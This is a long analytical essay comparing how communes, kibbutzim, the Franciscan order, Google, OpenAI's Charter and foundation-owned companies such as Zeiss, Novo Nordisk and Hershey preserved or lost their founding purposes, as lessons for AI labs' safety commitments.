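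A safety mission falls between the two. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a lab prevented, so an employee can keep believing in the lab's purpose through many disappointing years, much as a religious believer can. This also protects the belief from evidence that the lab is making things worse. The lab's particular rules lack this protection, because a product manager can always ask what six more weeks of testing will achieve and expect a practical answer.

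### The kibbutzim and better pay elsewhere

Israel's kibbutzim, communal settlements that began in 1910, are a useful comparison because most were secular and many lasted for generations. Members of a traditional kibbutz pooled their earnings and received roughly equal shares, whatever their job.

Ritual seems to have made a difference even among kibbutz members. Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle (2003) had pairs of members from the same kibbutz play an anonymous game in which each could take money from a shared envelope of 100 shekels. If their requests added up to more than 100, neither got anything. Otherwise, whatever they left grew by half before they divided it. Men on religious kibbutzim who often prayed together took the least. Praying together may have made them more cooperative, or they may have prayed together more often because they were already cooperative.

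In *The Limits of Equality* (2008) and later work, the economist Ran Abramitzky studied how outside wages affected equality. He followed people between the 1983 and 1995 censuses and found that educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. People who joined tended to have earned less than others before they came. Equal sharing therefore appealed more to low earners than to high earners.

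A hypothetical kibbutz of three members shows how one departure can lead to another. The members could earn 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000 shekels a year outside. They produce the same amounts inside and split the total equally, so each receives 40,000. The most productive member would earn 10,000 more by leaving, but would forfeit a share of the kibbutz's houses and factory, which is worth 15,000 a year to each member. Staying is therefore worth 55,000, and all three stay. If a financial crisis cuts the property benefit to 4,000, staying is worth only 44,000 and the most productive member leaves. The remaining two would then each receive 35,000, or 39,000 with the property benefit, so the member who could earn 40,000 outside leaves too.

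After the debt crisis of the 1980s, many kibbutzim gave up full equality and began paying members according to their work. Abramitzky found that wealthier kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing, because their members had more to lose by leaving. He also partly credited socialist conviction. That conviction had been strong among the founders, but their children were born into the kibbutz and hadn't chosen it.

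Schwartz explains the decline of the American communes similarly. He argues that most failed because they could not compete with a surrounding society that offered individuals more tolerance and opportunity.

AI labs face outside offers for their staff far larger than any kibbutz faced for its members. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic would not break its pay scale to match individual offers. Staff who refused Meta gave up a lot of guaranteed money, which is better evidence of attachment than anything they could say in an interview. It is less clear what they were attached to, since many also held shares that they could expect to rise in value.

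A lab can avoid the kibbutz's problem of losing its most capable people by paying as much as its rivals, but then taking a job there no longer shows that a person cares about the mission.

### What longevity leaves out

Kanter's 25-year threshold measures whether the organisation survived. Oneida passed it, and its members then turned the commune into a joint-stock company, which made silverware long after complex marriage and common property had gone. The Harmony Society, by contrast, kept its founding sacrifice of celibacy, which left it with no children to carry it on. Celibacy and several schisms reduced its membership until it dissolved in 1905, according to the National Park Service's *Utopias in America*.

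Communal groups have made this complaint themselves. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) asks whether longevity alone should define success and whether short-lived communities were failures. Kanter's theory is also slanted toward longevity, because she defined commitment as people's willingness to do what maintains the group. A member can be fully committed in that sense to a group that has abandoned its purpose.

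Causation may also run backwards, because a community that lasts 80 years has more time to adopt a strict rule than one that collapses after three. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) discusses several of Kanter's critics, including the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson, who objected that she counted a community as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. He added that she counted mechanisms without measuring how strong each one was. John Hall reanalysed her data in 1988 and traced commitment to a common ethnic background and shared belief in otherworldly powers, neither of which a company could or should copy.

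Studies of modern communes give Kanter less support. Bader and colleagues followed 454 communes listed in a directory in 1995, of which 85 had disbanded by 2000. Religious communes survived more often than other communes (86% compared with 78%). In an analysis of the 233 communes with complete data, this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other characteristics. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. Joining fees and shared income, the closest measures of sacrifice and investment, had no clear effect.

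This test is statistically stronger than Kanter's, but it covers milder practices and only five years. Bader and colleagues also left out 96 communes they could not trace, many of which had probably dissolved. Their results cast doubt on whether small demands, such as a joining fee, help communes last, but don't show whether giving up marriage or all one's property does.

Rubin and colleagues measured satisfaction instead of longevity. They surveyed existing communities and got usable answers from 215, usually from one representative each. The number of commitment mechanisms a community used, from a list of 11, did not predict how satisfied it was with its decision-making. Communities without leaders, where members had an equal say, scored almost a point higher on a ten-point scale. However, satisfaction with decision-making is a poor measure of whether a community has kept to its purpose,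 and a representative may describe the community too favorably. The survey is therefore some evidence that strict demands do not make members content, but weaker evidence that they fail to preserve a mission.

### What binds people at the labs

Kanter also studied communes of the 1960s and 1970s. Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, a podcast page on her book, describes how she distinguished retreat communes, whose members mainly wanted to escape society, from service communes, which stayed in contact with society and tried to improve it. The service communes chose their members and projects more carefully and kept people committed for much longer. They are a closer model for a company, and a safety lab also aims to benefit people outside it and can be selective.

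The labs' ties to their people are mostly financial. The table classifies three of these ties by what a person gives up for them and what they make that person loyal to.

| Arrangement | Cost to the person | What it binds the person to |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring for belief in the mission | Almost nothing, unless the job pays less than the alternatives | The purpose, if the applicant is sincere |
| Unvested shares | Nothing while staying; the unvested shares on leaving | The company, and through it the share price |
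| Co-founders' pledge to give away 80% | Four-fifths of a fortune, once paid | The causes that receive the money |

Asking applicants why they care about safe AI does little to screen out insincere ones, because ambitious people can learn what to say. The answers were more credible when taking the job meant a sacrifice. Wojciech Zaremba told Wired in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value to join OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with no shares to offer. A researcher who joins a leading lab in 2026 may be just as sincere, but the high pay would also attract someone who wasn't. Lower pay would make joining a better sign of commitment, but labs would risk losing their most able people, as the kibbutzim did.

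Unvested shares are the clearest example of what Kanter calls investment. A company typically grants shares that become the employee's own over four years. Someone with a $4 million grant who resigns after one year gives up $3 million. She loses the same amount whether she leaves for a better job or because the lab has released a model she thinks is dangerous. OpenAI's exit agreements once put even vested equity at risk for departing staff who would not promise to avoid criticising the company. Vested shares that an employee can sell no longer give her a financial reason to stay, though she still has a financial interest in the company's share price until she sells them.

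The giving pledge works differently. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that staff had individually pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had committed to match. Because the founders' wealth is largely Anthropic stock, the pledge reduces what they personally lose if a safety decision lowers the share price. If a founder holds $10 billion in shares and a delayed release lowers the price by 10%, the founder loses $1 billion without a pledge. With one, the founder loses $200 million and the future recipients lose the other $800 million.

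The pledge weakens the selfish reason for putting revenue first but leaves an unselfish one. A founder who plans to spend the money on vaccines or safety research may feel that every rise in the share price will do good, and so may find a costly delay harder to justify. The pledge is also a mild sacrifice by the standards of the communes. A Shaker handed over everything on entry, while a founder who pledges 80% of $10 billion keeps $2 billion and can reconsider until the shares change hands.

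The pledge applies only to the people who made it. An executive who takes over from Amodei in 2035 will probably receive a large grant of shares, but will not inherit a duty to give any of them away. Anthropic could make a similar pledge a condition of the job, though that might deter some of the best candidates.

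## Founding texts and the people who reinterpret them

Founders' written instructions, unlike a giving pledge, can apply to everyone who comes after them. Somebody then has to decide what those instructions mean in situations the founders never saw. The Franciscans, a Catholic religious order, spent a century arguing over a few pages of such instructions.

### What Francis asked for

Francis of Assisi, an Italian merchant's son who had given up his property, wrote a Rule for his followers that the pope approved in 1223. As translated in Medieval Sourcebook's *The Rule of the Franciscan Order*, the Rule forbade the brothers to accept money "in any form either directly or through an intermediary". They could own nothing, including houses and land. Francis made one exception, allowing their superiors to work through "spiritual friends" to clothe the brothers and care for the sick, so long as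 they received no money. The Rule opened with a promise to obey the pope.

Francis dictated a Testament shortly before he died in October 1226, when the order was growing fast and he was anxious about its future. In Medieval Sourcebook's text of *The Testament of St. Francis*, he ordered the brothers never to ask the papal court for letters to secure a building or protect their preaching. He told their superiors not to add to his words or remove any, and to read them aloud whenever they read the Rule. He also banned explanatory notes and forbade anyone to say of his words, "This is what it means."

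Less than four years later, the order's leaders asked Pope Gregory IX whether they had to obey the Testament. Gregory had been Francis's friend and, as a cardinal, the order's official protector, and he said he knew Francis's intentions well. He ruled that the Testament did not bind them, because Francis had issued it without the consent of the brothers, especially the ministers who governed the provinces. Gregory added that Francis could not bind the next head of the order, because "an equal lacks authority over another equal" (translated in Capdox's *Quo elongati of Gregory IX (1230)*, on a Capuchin Franciscan site).

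Gregory's second argument applies to founders generally. Francis had charismatic authority, but his successor held the same office with the same powers. The Rule was safer than the Testament because the pope had approved it and every brother had promised to keep it.

### Using things without owning them

Gregory also explained how the friars could get what they needed without breaking the Rule's ban on money. They could name someone to receive a donor's money and make the purchases. Legally, this person acted for the donor or the seller, even though the friars had chosen him.

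Suppose a widow wants to give ten shillings to a friary that needs blankets. The friars send her to a shopkeeper, who takes the coins and buys the blankets. Under Gregory's ruling he is the widow's agent, so the friars have not received money through an intermediary. If the friars have other pressing needs, the shopkeeper can leave money with a spiritual friend of theirs, who spends it as the friars think best.

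Gregory dealt with property in a similar way. He ruled that the friars could own nothing, individually or together, but could use books and equipment and live in houses that belonged to other people. In 1245 Pope Innocent IV declared that the papacy owned whatever the friars used, unless the donor had kept ownership, so a friar could now live in a large stone convent with a good library without owning any of it.

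No one had changed a word of the Rule. The brothers revered the text, so openly repealing its ban on money would have been very difficult. But the popes had recognised authority to interpret it, and they could change what the ban required by deciding who counted as an agent and what counted as ownership. They also had a use for an order of mobile, educated preachers.

Defenders of these rulings have a good case. The Medieval Sourcebook's introduction to the Rule describes how the friars preached in cities that had outgrown their clergy. By the end of the thirteenth century, most of the leading scholars at the major universities were Franciscans or members of a similar order, the Dominicans. The friars could hardly have preached and studied without buildings and books. The order also had practical problems from the beginning. According to Capdox, the first friars in England worried about debt,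 and the order was already making its own rules while Francis was alive. The historian Felice Accrocca, whose article the site summarises, credits Gregory with recognising changes that many friars wanted.

If the mission was to preach, it survived and flourished. But Francis treated poverty as much more than a means to preaching. In the Rule, he told the brothers that poverty had made them heirs to the kingdom of heaven. The defenders can fairly say that the order achieved more by reinterpreting him, but not that it did what he asked.

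### The Spirituals and John XXII

Pope Nicholas III tried to settle the matter in 1279 with a formal ruling, *Exiit qui seminat*. The translation in the British Academy's *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty* begins with whether the friars had to follow every counsel in the Gospels, a question Gregory had already answered in 1230. Nicholas confirmed that the friars could use things without owning them and taught that Christ had lived in this kind of poverty. Like Francis, he banned glosses on his text.

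The Spirituals, a strict minority of Franciscans, followed the theologian Peter John Olivi, who argued that the vow of poverty required friars to use little as well as own nothing. By that standard, a friar who dined well every night at the papacy's expense was breaking his vow. Most Franciscans agreed that friars should live simply but denied that the vow itself required it.

Pope John XXII sided with the majority. In 1317 he ordered the Spirituals to obey their superiors about clothing and food stores, and in 1318 the authorities in Marseille burned four friars who refused. He then turned against the majority's position. In March 1322 he lifted Nicholas's ban on glosses. That December he gave up papal ownership of most of the goods the friars used, arguing that use cannot be separated from ownership for things that are consumed in use, such as food. In November 1323 he declared it heresy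 to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing.

Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, had helped suppress the Spirituals, but he now defended the older rulings against the pope, and fled the papal court in 1328. For 90 years the order had relied on favourable papal interpretations of its Rule, and a new pope used the same authority to withdraw them.

The Rule survived all these disputes and is still in use. Later reformers also returned to the Testament to argue for stricter poverty. Preserving the founder's words did not preserve their original meaning, but it let critics show how far the order had moved.

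### "Don't be evil"

Google's best-known founding text, "Don't be evil", featured prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 initial public offering. The motto was not legally binding, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote in the prospectus that Google would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains", but they did not name anything Google would refuse to do.

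In 2003 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told Wired that evil was whatever "Sergey says is evil". He was probably joking, but he had identified Sergey Brin as the person who interpreted the company's motto, "Don't be evil". Brin and his co-founder, Larry Page, gave up their executive posts in 2019.

Google's motto, "Don't be evil", lost its prominence over time. Alphabet, the parent company that Google's founders created in 2015, told its employees to "do the right thing" instead. In 2018 Google removed most mentions of the motto from its code of conduct, though it kept the phrase in the last line. Critics accuse Google of abandoning the motto in practice, but neither side can prove its case because the motto doesn't define evil. Google's later AI Principles named specific uses that it would avoid, so outsiders could more easily see when it revised the principles.

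### The OpenAI Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI made much more specific promises in the Charter it published in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. The rest of the Charter sets out four principles.

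| Principle | What OpenAI promised | What its leaders must later decide |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | To use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and put its duty to humanity first | How much concentration is undue |
| Long-term safety | To do safety research and encourage others to use it; to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Which projects are careful enough, and how close they are |
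| Technical leadership | To stay at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough | Whether staying ahead still serves the mission |
| Cooperative orientation | To work with other institutions and publish most of its research for the time being | Whether secrecy is for safety or for commercial advantage |

OpenAI's promises about safety and technical leadership can conflict. If a careful rival moves ahead, the safety promise requires OpenAI to help it, but an executive who would rather catch up can cite the promise to stay at the cutting edge.

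### Who decides when OpenAI must step aside

OpenAI's promise to stop competing, often called the stop-and-assist commitment, applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. It named no one to judge whether the conditions had been met, so the decision falls by default to OpenAI, which would have the most to lose.

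Suppose OpenAI's forecasters give a rival a 45% chance of building AGI within two years, while an outside panel puts it at 60%. Nobody can observe the true probability, so both estimates may be defensible, but only the panel's would trigger the promise. Even if OpenAI accepted the panel's estimate, it could argue that its own chances were just as good, so the rival was not ahead. It could also question whether the rival was safety-conscious.

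In November 2026 Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's AI development was safe, according to *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026). He was commenting on a competitor, not making a ruling under the Charter. But a chief executive with such doubts could sincerely conclude that the promise does not cover Anthropic, even though Anthropic was founded as a safety company.

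Stepping aside would also be much more expensive than in 2018, because OpenAI now has investors and large contracts for computing power. Competition law could be another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which accompanied OpenAI's restructuring, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They must therefore ignore shareholders' losses if stepping aside is a safety issue, but may consider them if it is an ordinary business decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

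### The Charter's standing in 2026

The Charter kept an official role after OpenAI's restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI committed its new for-profit company to using the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. The agreement with California describes the Charter in the same way, but the specific duty it creates is to publish the text.

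Six months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman did not mention the Charter or the promise to step aside. The closest he came was saying that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration might lead to a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Altman also said that OpenAI's principles could change and promised to be open about when, how and why.

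OpenAI had not withdrawn its Charter, and in June 2026 its website still carried the full text, including the promise to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Euronews (2026) therefore overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would no longer do this. But also in June, OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda by saying that five new principles guided its work.

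In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the Charter's promise to give way to another company, and to describe how it had prepared to do so. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2018, OpenAI had worried that competition would leave too little time for safety. The November statement also proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so OpenAI still sees a need for restraint. It now favours common rules over having one company give way to another.

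The promise is therefore still formally in force, but OpenAI has never publicly invoked it and its leaders have stopped repeating it. The Franciscans needed a papal ruling to set aside the Testament, whereas a company can let a promise lapse by no longer mentioning it, and outsiders may take years to notice.

### How OpenAI's mission lost the word "safely"

American nonprofits must describe their mission or main activities in an annual tax return. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found six versions in the nine returns.

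| Tax year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with general-purpose AI; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
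| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the aim is AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

When OpenAI's 2024 tax return became public in November 2025, most of the attention went to the absence of the word "safely" from its mission statement. The word had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that it had been in every earlier one. But every version before 2024 had mentioned safe AI in some form, and the new one did not mention safety at all. It also dropped the phrase about financial return, which OpenAI had kept for five years after it began taking investors' money.

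Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who drew attention to the change, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if the mission does not mention safety. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by building safe AGI and sharing the benefits. OpenAI said the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

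The dates partly support OpenAI. The single sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI used wording in the tax return that had been public for more than six years. However, the tax return omits the detailed promises about safety that follow that sentence in the Charter.

An outside interpreter can restore the meaning of a lab's mission as well as weaken it. In an October 2025 announcement, Delaware's attorney general read safety back into OpenAI's mission by describing it as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Her reading matters because under Delaware law she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity.

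A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity needs this kind of interpretation because nearly any decision can be made to fit it. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interests. This conclusion is sweeping, but the wording of the purpose alone would do little to prevent a lab from acting that way.

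### Texts that are harder to reinterpret

A promise is harder to explain away if outsiders can see when it applies. Anyone could check whether a rival's model had passed a published test first, but nobody can observe a 50% chance of success within two years. Even a promise with an observable condition can still be reinterpreted. It was easy to see whether a friar had taken coins, yet Gregory got around the ban by redefining whose agent the shopkeeper was.

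Who interprets a founding text therefore matters as much as its wording. The pope was outside the order, but he had his own plans for it. A better interpreter of the stop-and-assist promise would be a named body that has no stake in OpenAI or its rivals and must publish its reasons.

The text also needs protection from amendment, and successors have to accept that protection. Francis tried to prevent any change, but his Testament failed at the first challenge because the brothers had never agreed to it. OpenAI's agreement with California protects the company's mission more effectively. To change the mission, the company needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. Neither requirement mentions the Charter, so the broad mission statement, which is easy to reinterpret, has more protection than the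 Charter's specific promise to step aside.

OpenAI could have written that promise to name three public research institutes and to require it to stop training larger models within 30 days if the institutes found that a rival had passed certain capability and safety tests six months ahead of it. Changing the promise might also have required a two-thirds vote of the Foundation's board and a year's public notice. Future executives could still break such a promise, but they would find it hard to claim they were keeping it.

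The drawback is that AI tests go out of date quickly, and one written in 2018 would be useless now. A lab must be able to replace them, just as the friars needed some way to pay for blankets. If it had to give a year's notice, the lab could still update an old test, but it could not rewrite one in the week a rival was about to overtake it.

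## Companies that tied their purpose to ownership or contract

Whoever controls a company's shares can usually replace directors who would keep the founders' promises, however well those promises are worded. Some founders have dealt with this by giving their shares to a body that nobody owns. Others sold their company and relied on a contract with the buyer. Examples of both are old enough to show what happened when an owner, a government or a parent company wanted to depart from what the founders had promised.

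### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a foundation that has no owners and controls a company under a fixed charter. Bosch, Rolex and the Indian group Tata have such owners (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018, *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*). These foundations are most common in Denmark, where they control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk (PhiLab, *Danish Industrial Foundations*).

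The founder gives the foundation enough shares to control the company and cannot take them back. The foundation votes those shares at the company's general meeting and so elects the company's directors. It receives dividends on the shares, which it reinvests or spends on the purposes in its charter. Those purposes usually include keeping the company going, and often research or charity.

The charter also sets the rules for choosing the foundation's own board. Many boards choose their own successors, and the founder's relatives often remain members. Some founders instead gave the choice to outsiders, such as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, which selects the board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

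Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and a competitor offers $3 billion for it. An investor with 10% of the shares would gain $100 million by accepting. If a foundation holds the controlling shares, its board members would gain nothing personally from selling them, because the money would go to the foundation. Selling would also break a charter that requires the foundation to keep the company. Without the foundation's shares, the competitor could not get control even if it bought all the others.

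Family ownership protects a company's purpose less securely than foundation ownership, because a founder's grandchildren can sell. But the people who lose money when a foundation's board does badly cannot vote to remove it, so much depends on who appoints the board and what the charter requires it to protect.

### Carl Zeiss after Ernst Abbe

Ernst Abbe was a physicist whose calculations gave microscope design a scientific basis. In 1875 he became a partner in Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena, Germany. He first planned to give his shares to the University of Jena, but the law prevented it, according to a timeline by the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (Carl Zeiss Foundation). Abbe set up this foundation in May 1889, a few months after Zeiss died. Two years later he transferred to it his own shares, and those of Zeiss's son, in the optical company and its sister glassworks, Schott.

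Abbe's 1889 deed had 17 paragraphs, mostly about funding science. His 1896 statute had 122 paragraphs and became the constitution of both companies. According to Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Statute*, he described the rules on management and employment in detail because he wanted to bind the foundation to them permanently. Every employee received a copy of the statute.

The rights in the statute were legally enforceable, according to *Zeiss Company History* (2019) from ABDO, a British opticians' association. The company could never cut an agreed wage, had to compensate people it laid off, and owed most workers a disability or retirement pension after five years. *Carl Zeiss Stiftung*, an encyclopedia entry, also lists profit sharing and a nine-hour day, which the company shortened to eight hours in 1900.

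Abbe gave away his shares before he died in January 1905, so no heir could sell them. His limit on executives' pay still applied 25 years later. *Report on the Firm of Carl Zeiss, Jena*, which Allied investigators compiled in 1945, reprints a 1930 lecture in which Schomerus, the head of personnel, described the limit. Nobody could earn more than ten times the average income of workers over the age of 25 who had been at the firm for more than three years.

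Abbe had placed the foundation under the government department responsible for the University of Jena, which protected it from speculators but not from the government itself. After the Nazis came to power in 1933, a committed party supporter became the foundation's commissioner, and the authorities rewrote the statute to remove the rule against considering an employee's origin, religion or politics. Managers and Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, resisted, and the dispute ended in a lawsuit against Thuringia's interior minister. The old statute came back into force only in November 1945.

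By then the foundation was about to lose its factories. American troops withdrawing from Jena in June 1945 took 122 key employees west. The Soviet authorities removed about 94% of the factories' equipment, and in 1948 the state expropriated both companies. The employees in the west built a new optical factory at Oberkochen, and the foundation obtained a second legal seat nearby. For four decades there were two foundations and two companies called Zeiss. The companies sued each other over the name until they agreed in 1971 to divide the rights to it by territory. The two sides reunited after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

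Until 2004 the foundation ran Zeiss and Schott directly, and each business was liable for the other's debts. The foundation's leaders wanted to separate them, but employee representatives disagreed about how much of Abbe's statute anyone could change. The dispute went to the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, which confirmed that the foundation could adapt the statute to new conditions, within the limits the statute set. The two businesses became separate companies in July 2004, with the foundation as their only shareholder.

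The table compares Abbe's rules with the version in force since August 2024, which the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) publishes in German and English.

| Subject | Under Abbe's statute | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The foundation owned Zeiss and controlled Schott | The foundation owns all of both and may sell shares only to save one of them, or if it dissolves |
| Working day | Nine hours at most, eight in practice from 1900 | Eight hours, unless a collective agreement differs |
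| Wages | No cuts | No one-sided cuts, unless a collective agreement allows them |
| Pensions | A legal claim, usually after five years | Still a claim that employees can take to court |
| Profit sharing | A right | The companies will "examine the possibility" |
| Top pay | Ten times the average for experienced workers | A "reasonable relationship" to duties, performance and the company's position |

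The rules on ownership and pensions lasted best. The limit on managers' pay and the right to a share of profits, which took the most from managers and the company, became discretionary. Some of the other rules mattered less by 2004 because German labour law had come to require protections similar to Abbe's.

The companies were less firmly bound to fund science. The foundation resumed its science grants only in 2006, when the newly separated companies paid their first dividends. Under the current rules, a company with little equity pays no dividend, and even the strongest may pay out no more than 14% of its profit. On a profit of €500 million, the strongest company would pay between €25 million and €70 million. *Unternehmensverbundene Stiftung zur Sicherung des Unternehmens* (2014), an editorial in a German law journal, notes that the foundation has never legally been a charity.

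The foundation's rules make it unusually hard to sell its companies or change the rules themselves. Two state ministers, from Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia, appoint a Shareholder Council that votes the foundation's shares. A sale to rescue one of the companies needs the consent of both ministers and every council member. The ministers may amend a rule only if changed conditions have made it unworkable or contrary to what Abbe evidently intended (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2021, English text). A state regulator must then approve the amendment, and any employee has a year to challenge it in court. Abbe's descendants in Germany, to the third generation, can also sue. Nobody may change the foundation's purposes or the rules on amendment.

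### How Novo Nordisk's foundation controls it with 28% of the capital

Zeiss has no outside shareholders, so it cannot raise money by selling shares. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, can, because it has two classes of share. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* explains that an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds all the A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings, and the foundation's articles forbid it to part with them. Anyone can buy B shares on the stock exchange.

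The table takes its share and vote counts from Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025) and the total holding from a Novo Holdings fact sheet.

| Shares | Portion of capital | Portion of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All A shares | 24.1% | 76.0% |
| All B shares | 75.9% | 24.0% |
| The foundation's A and B shares together | 28.1% | 77.3% |

A shares carry ten times as many votes as B shares per unit of capital, so they hold a majority whenever they make up more than one-eleventh of the capital, or about 9.1%. Novo Nordisk could more than triple its B shares before the A shares lost their majority. The Novo Nordisk Foundation states that its articles also require it to keep a controlling interest in both Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis.

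The foundation used this power in autumn 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly. It wanted to replace many more of the company's directors than the board proposed. The chair and six other independent directors gave up their seats. In November, the foundation's 77% of the votes ensured that shareholders elected its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board.

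This passes the test of power, because the foundation prevailed against the people running the company. But it stepped in over commercial performance, which its purposes allow. Novo Nordisk lists four in its annual report: a stable basis for the business and research of the companies the foundation owns, support for medical research, support for hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social aims. The list does not include the price of insulin, for instance. The foundation can spend its dividends on the public good while the company behaves much like other drug makers.

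### What Danish records show about long life

Thomsen and colleagues looked beyond famous survivors such as Zeiss. They compared 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 with other limited companies, of which there were about 50,000 in any given year. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers also compared the foundation-owned companies with large companies and with family firms.

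Foundation-owned companies had an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders often set up the foundation about 30 years after starting the business, and companies that fail earlier never get one. The researchers therefore also looked at companies that had already reached the age of 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned companies and 20% of the others still existed at 60. However, foundation-owned companies were not clearly less likely than family firms to close or disappear into a merger in a given year.

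After adjusting for the number of executives and other differences, the researchers found 0.07 fewer executive departures a year at foundation-owned companies than at other companies, and about 0.03 fewer than at family firms. The unadjusted averages were higher for foundation-owned companies, at 0.13 departures a year compared with 0.07 at other companies, but foundation-owned companies also had more executives. The adjusted difference from other companies disappeared after a loss-making year. Foundations may find it easier to dismiss managers than families do, since a family often has to dismiss a relative.

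The 2018 paper did not test whether foundation ownership makes companies more profitable. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) had found that, among Denmark's 300 largest companies, those owned by foundations had slightly better results between 1982 and 1992. This evidence is old, but it gives no sign that the companies' long survival comes with poor profits. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that founders who already plan for the long term tend to choose a foundation, in which case ownership may explain only part of the difference. They disclosed in a correction, *Corrigendum* (2019), that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research.

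As evidence about missions, the study has the same weakness as Kanter's 25-year cutoff for communes, because it measures how long organisations last, not whether they keep their purpose. The researchers also left out foundations whose charitable work mattered more than their business, the ones most like a safety lab.

### When the Hershey trustees wanted to sell

A charter removes the profit motive for the people in control, but they may still want to sell the company for other reasons. The American chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave control of his company to a trust whose 1909 deed requires it to support a school for poor children. In 2002 the trust held 31% of the company's common shares and 77% of the votes, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. That July the trustees announced they were looking for a buyer.

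The trustees had a respectable argument for selling. Trustees have a legal duty to protect a charity's money, and Education Week (2002) quotes them as wanting to "diversify and protect the assets". Just Food reported that more than half of the school's $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey shares, so a 40% fall in the share price would have cost the school over a billion dollars. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered about $12.5 billion for all of Hershey.

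Former pupils and residents of the town of Hershey, where the company employed about 6,200 people, campaigned against the sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who supervised charities in the state, asked a court to stop it. He argued that the trustees needed the court's approval and that a sale would irreparably harm the town. According to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*, the trust's lawyer replied that Fisher was exceeding his authority and intruding on the trustees' powers. Fisher was also running for governor and needed votes in that part of the state, according to The Middle Market.

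A judge temporarily blocked the sale, and in September the trustees gave up. They promised Fisher in writing not to sell control without court approval. The judge later ordered them to notify the attorney general promptly if they intended to sell, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. State law now also requires them to prove in court that a sale would serve the charity's interests, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hershey Trust Pressured to Expedite Governance Changes* explains.

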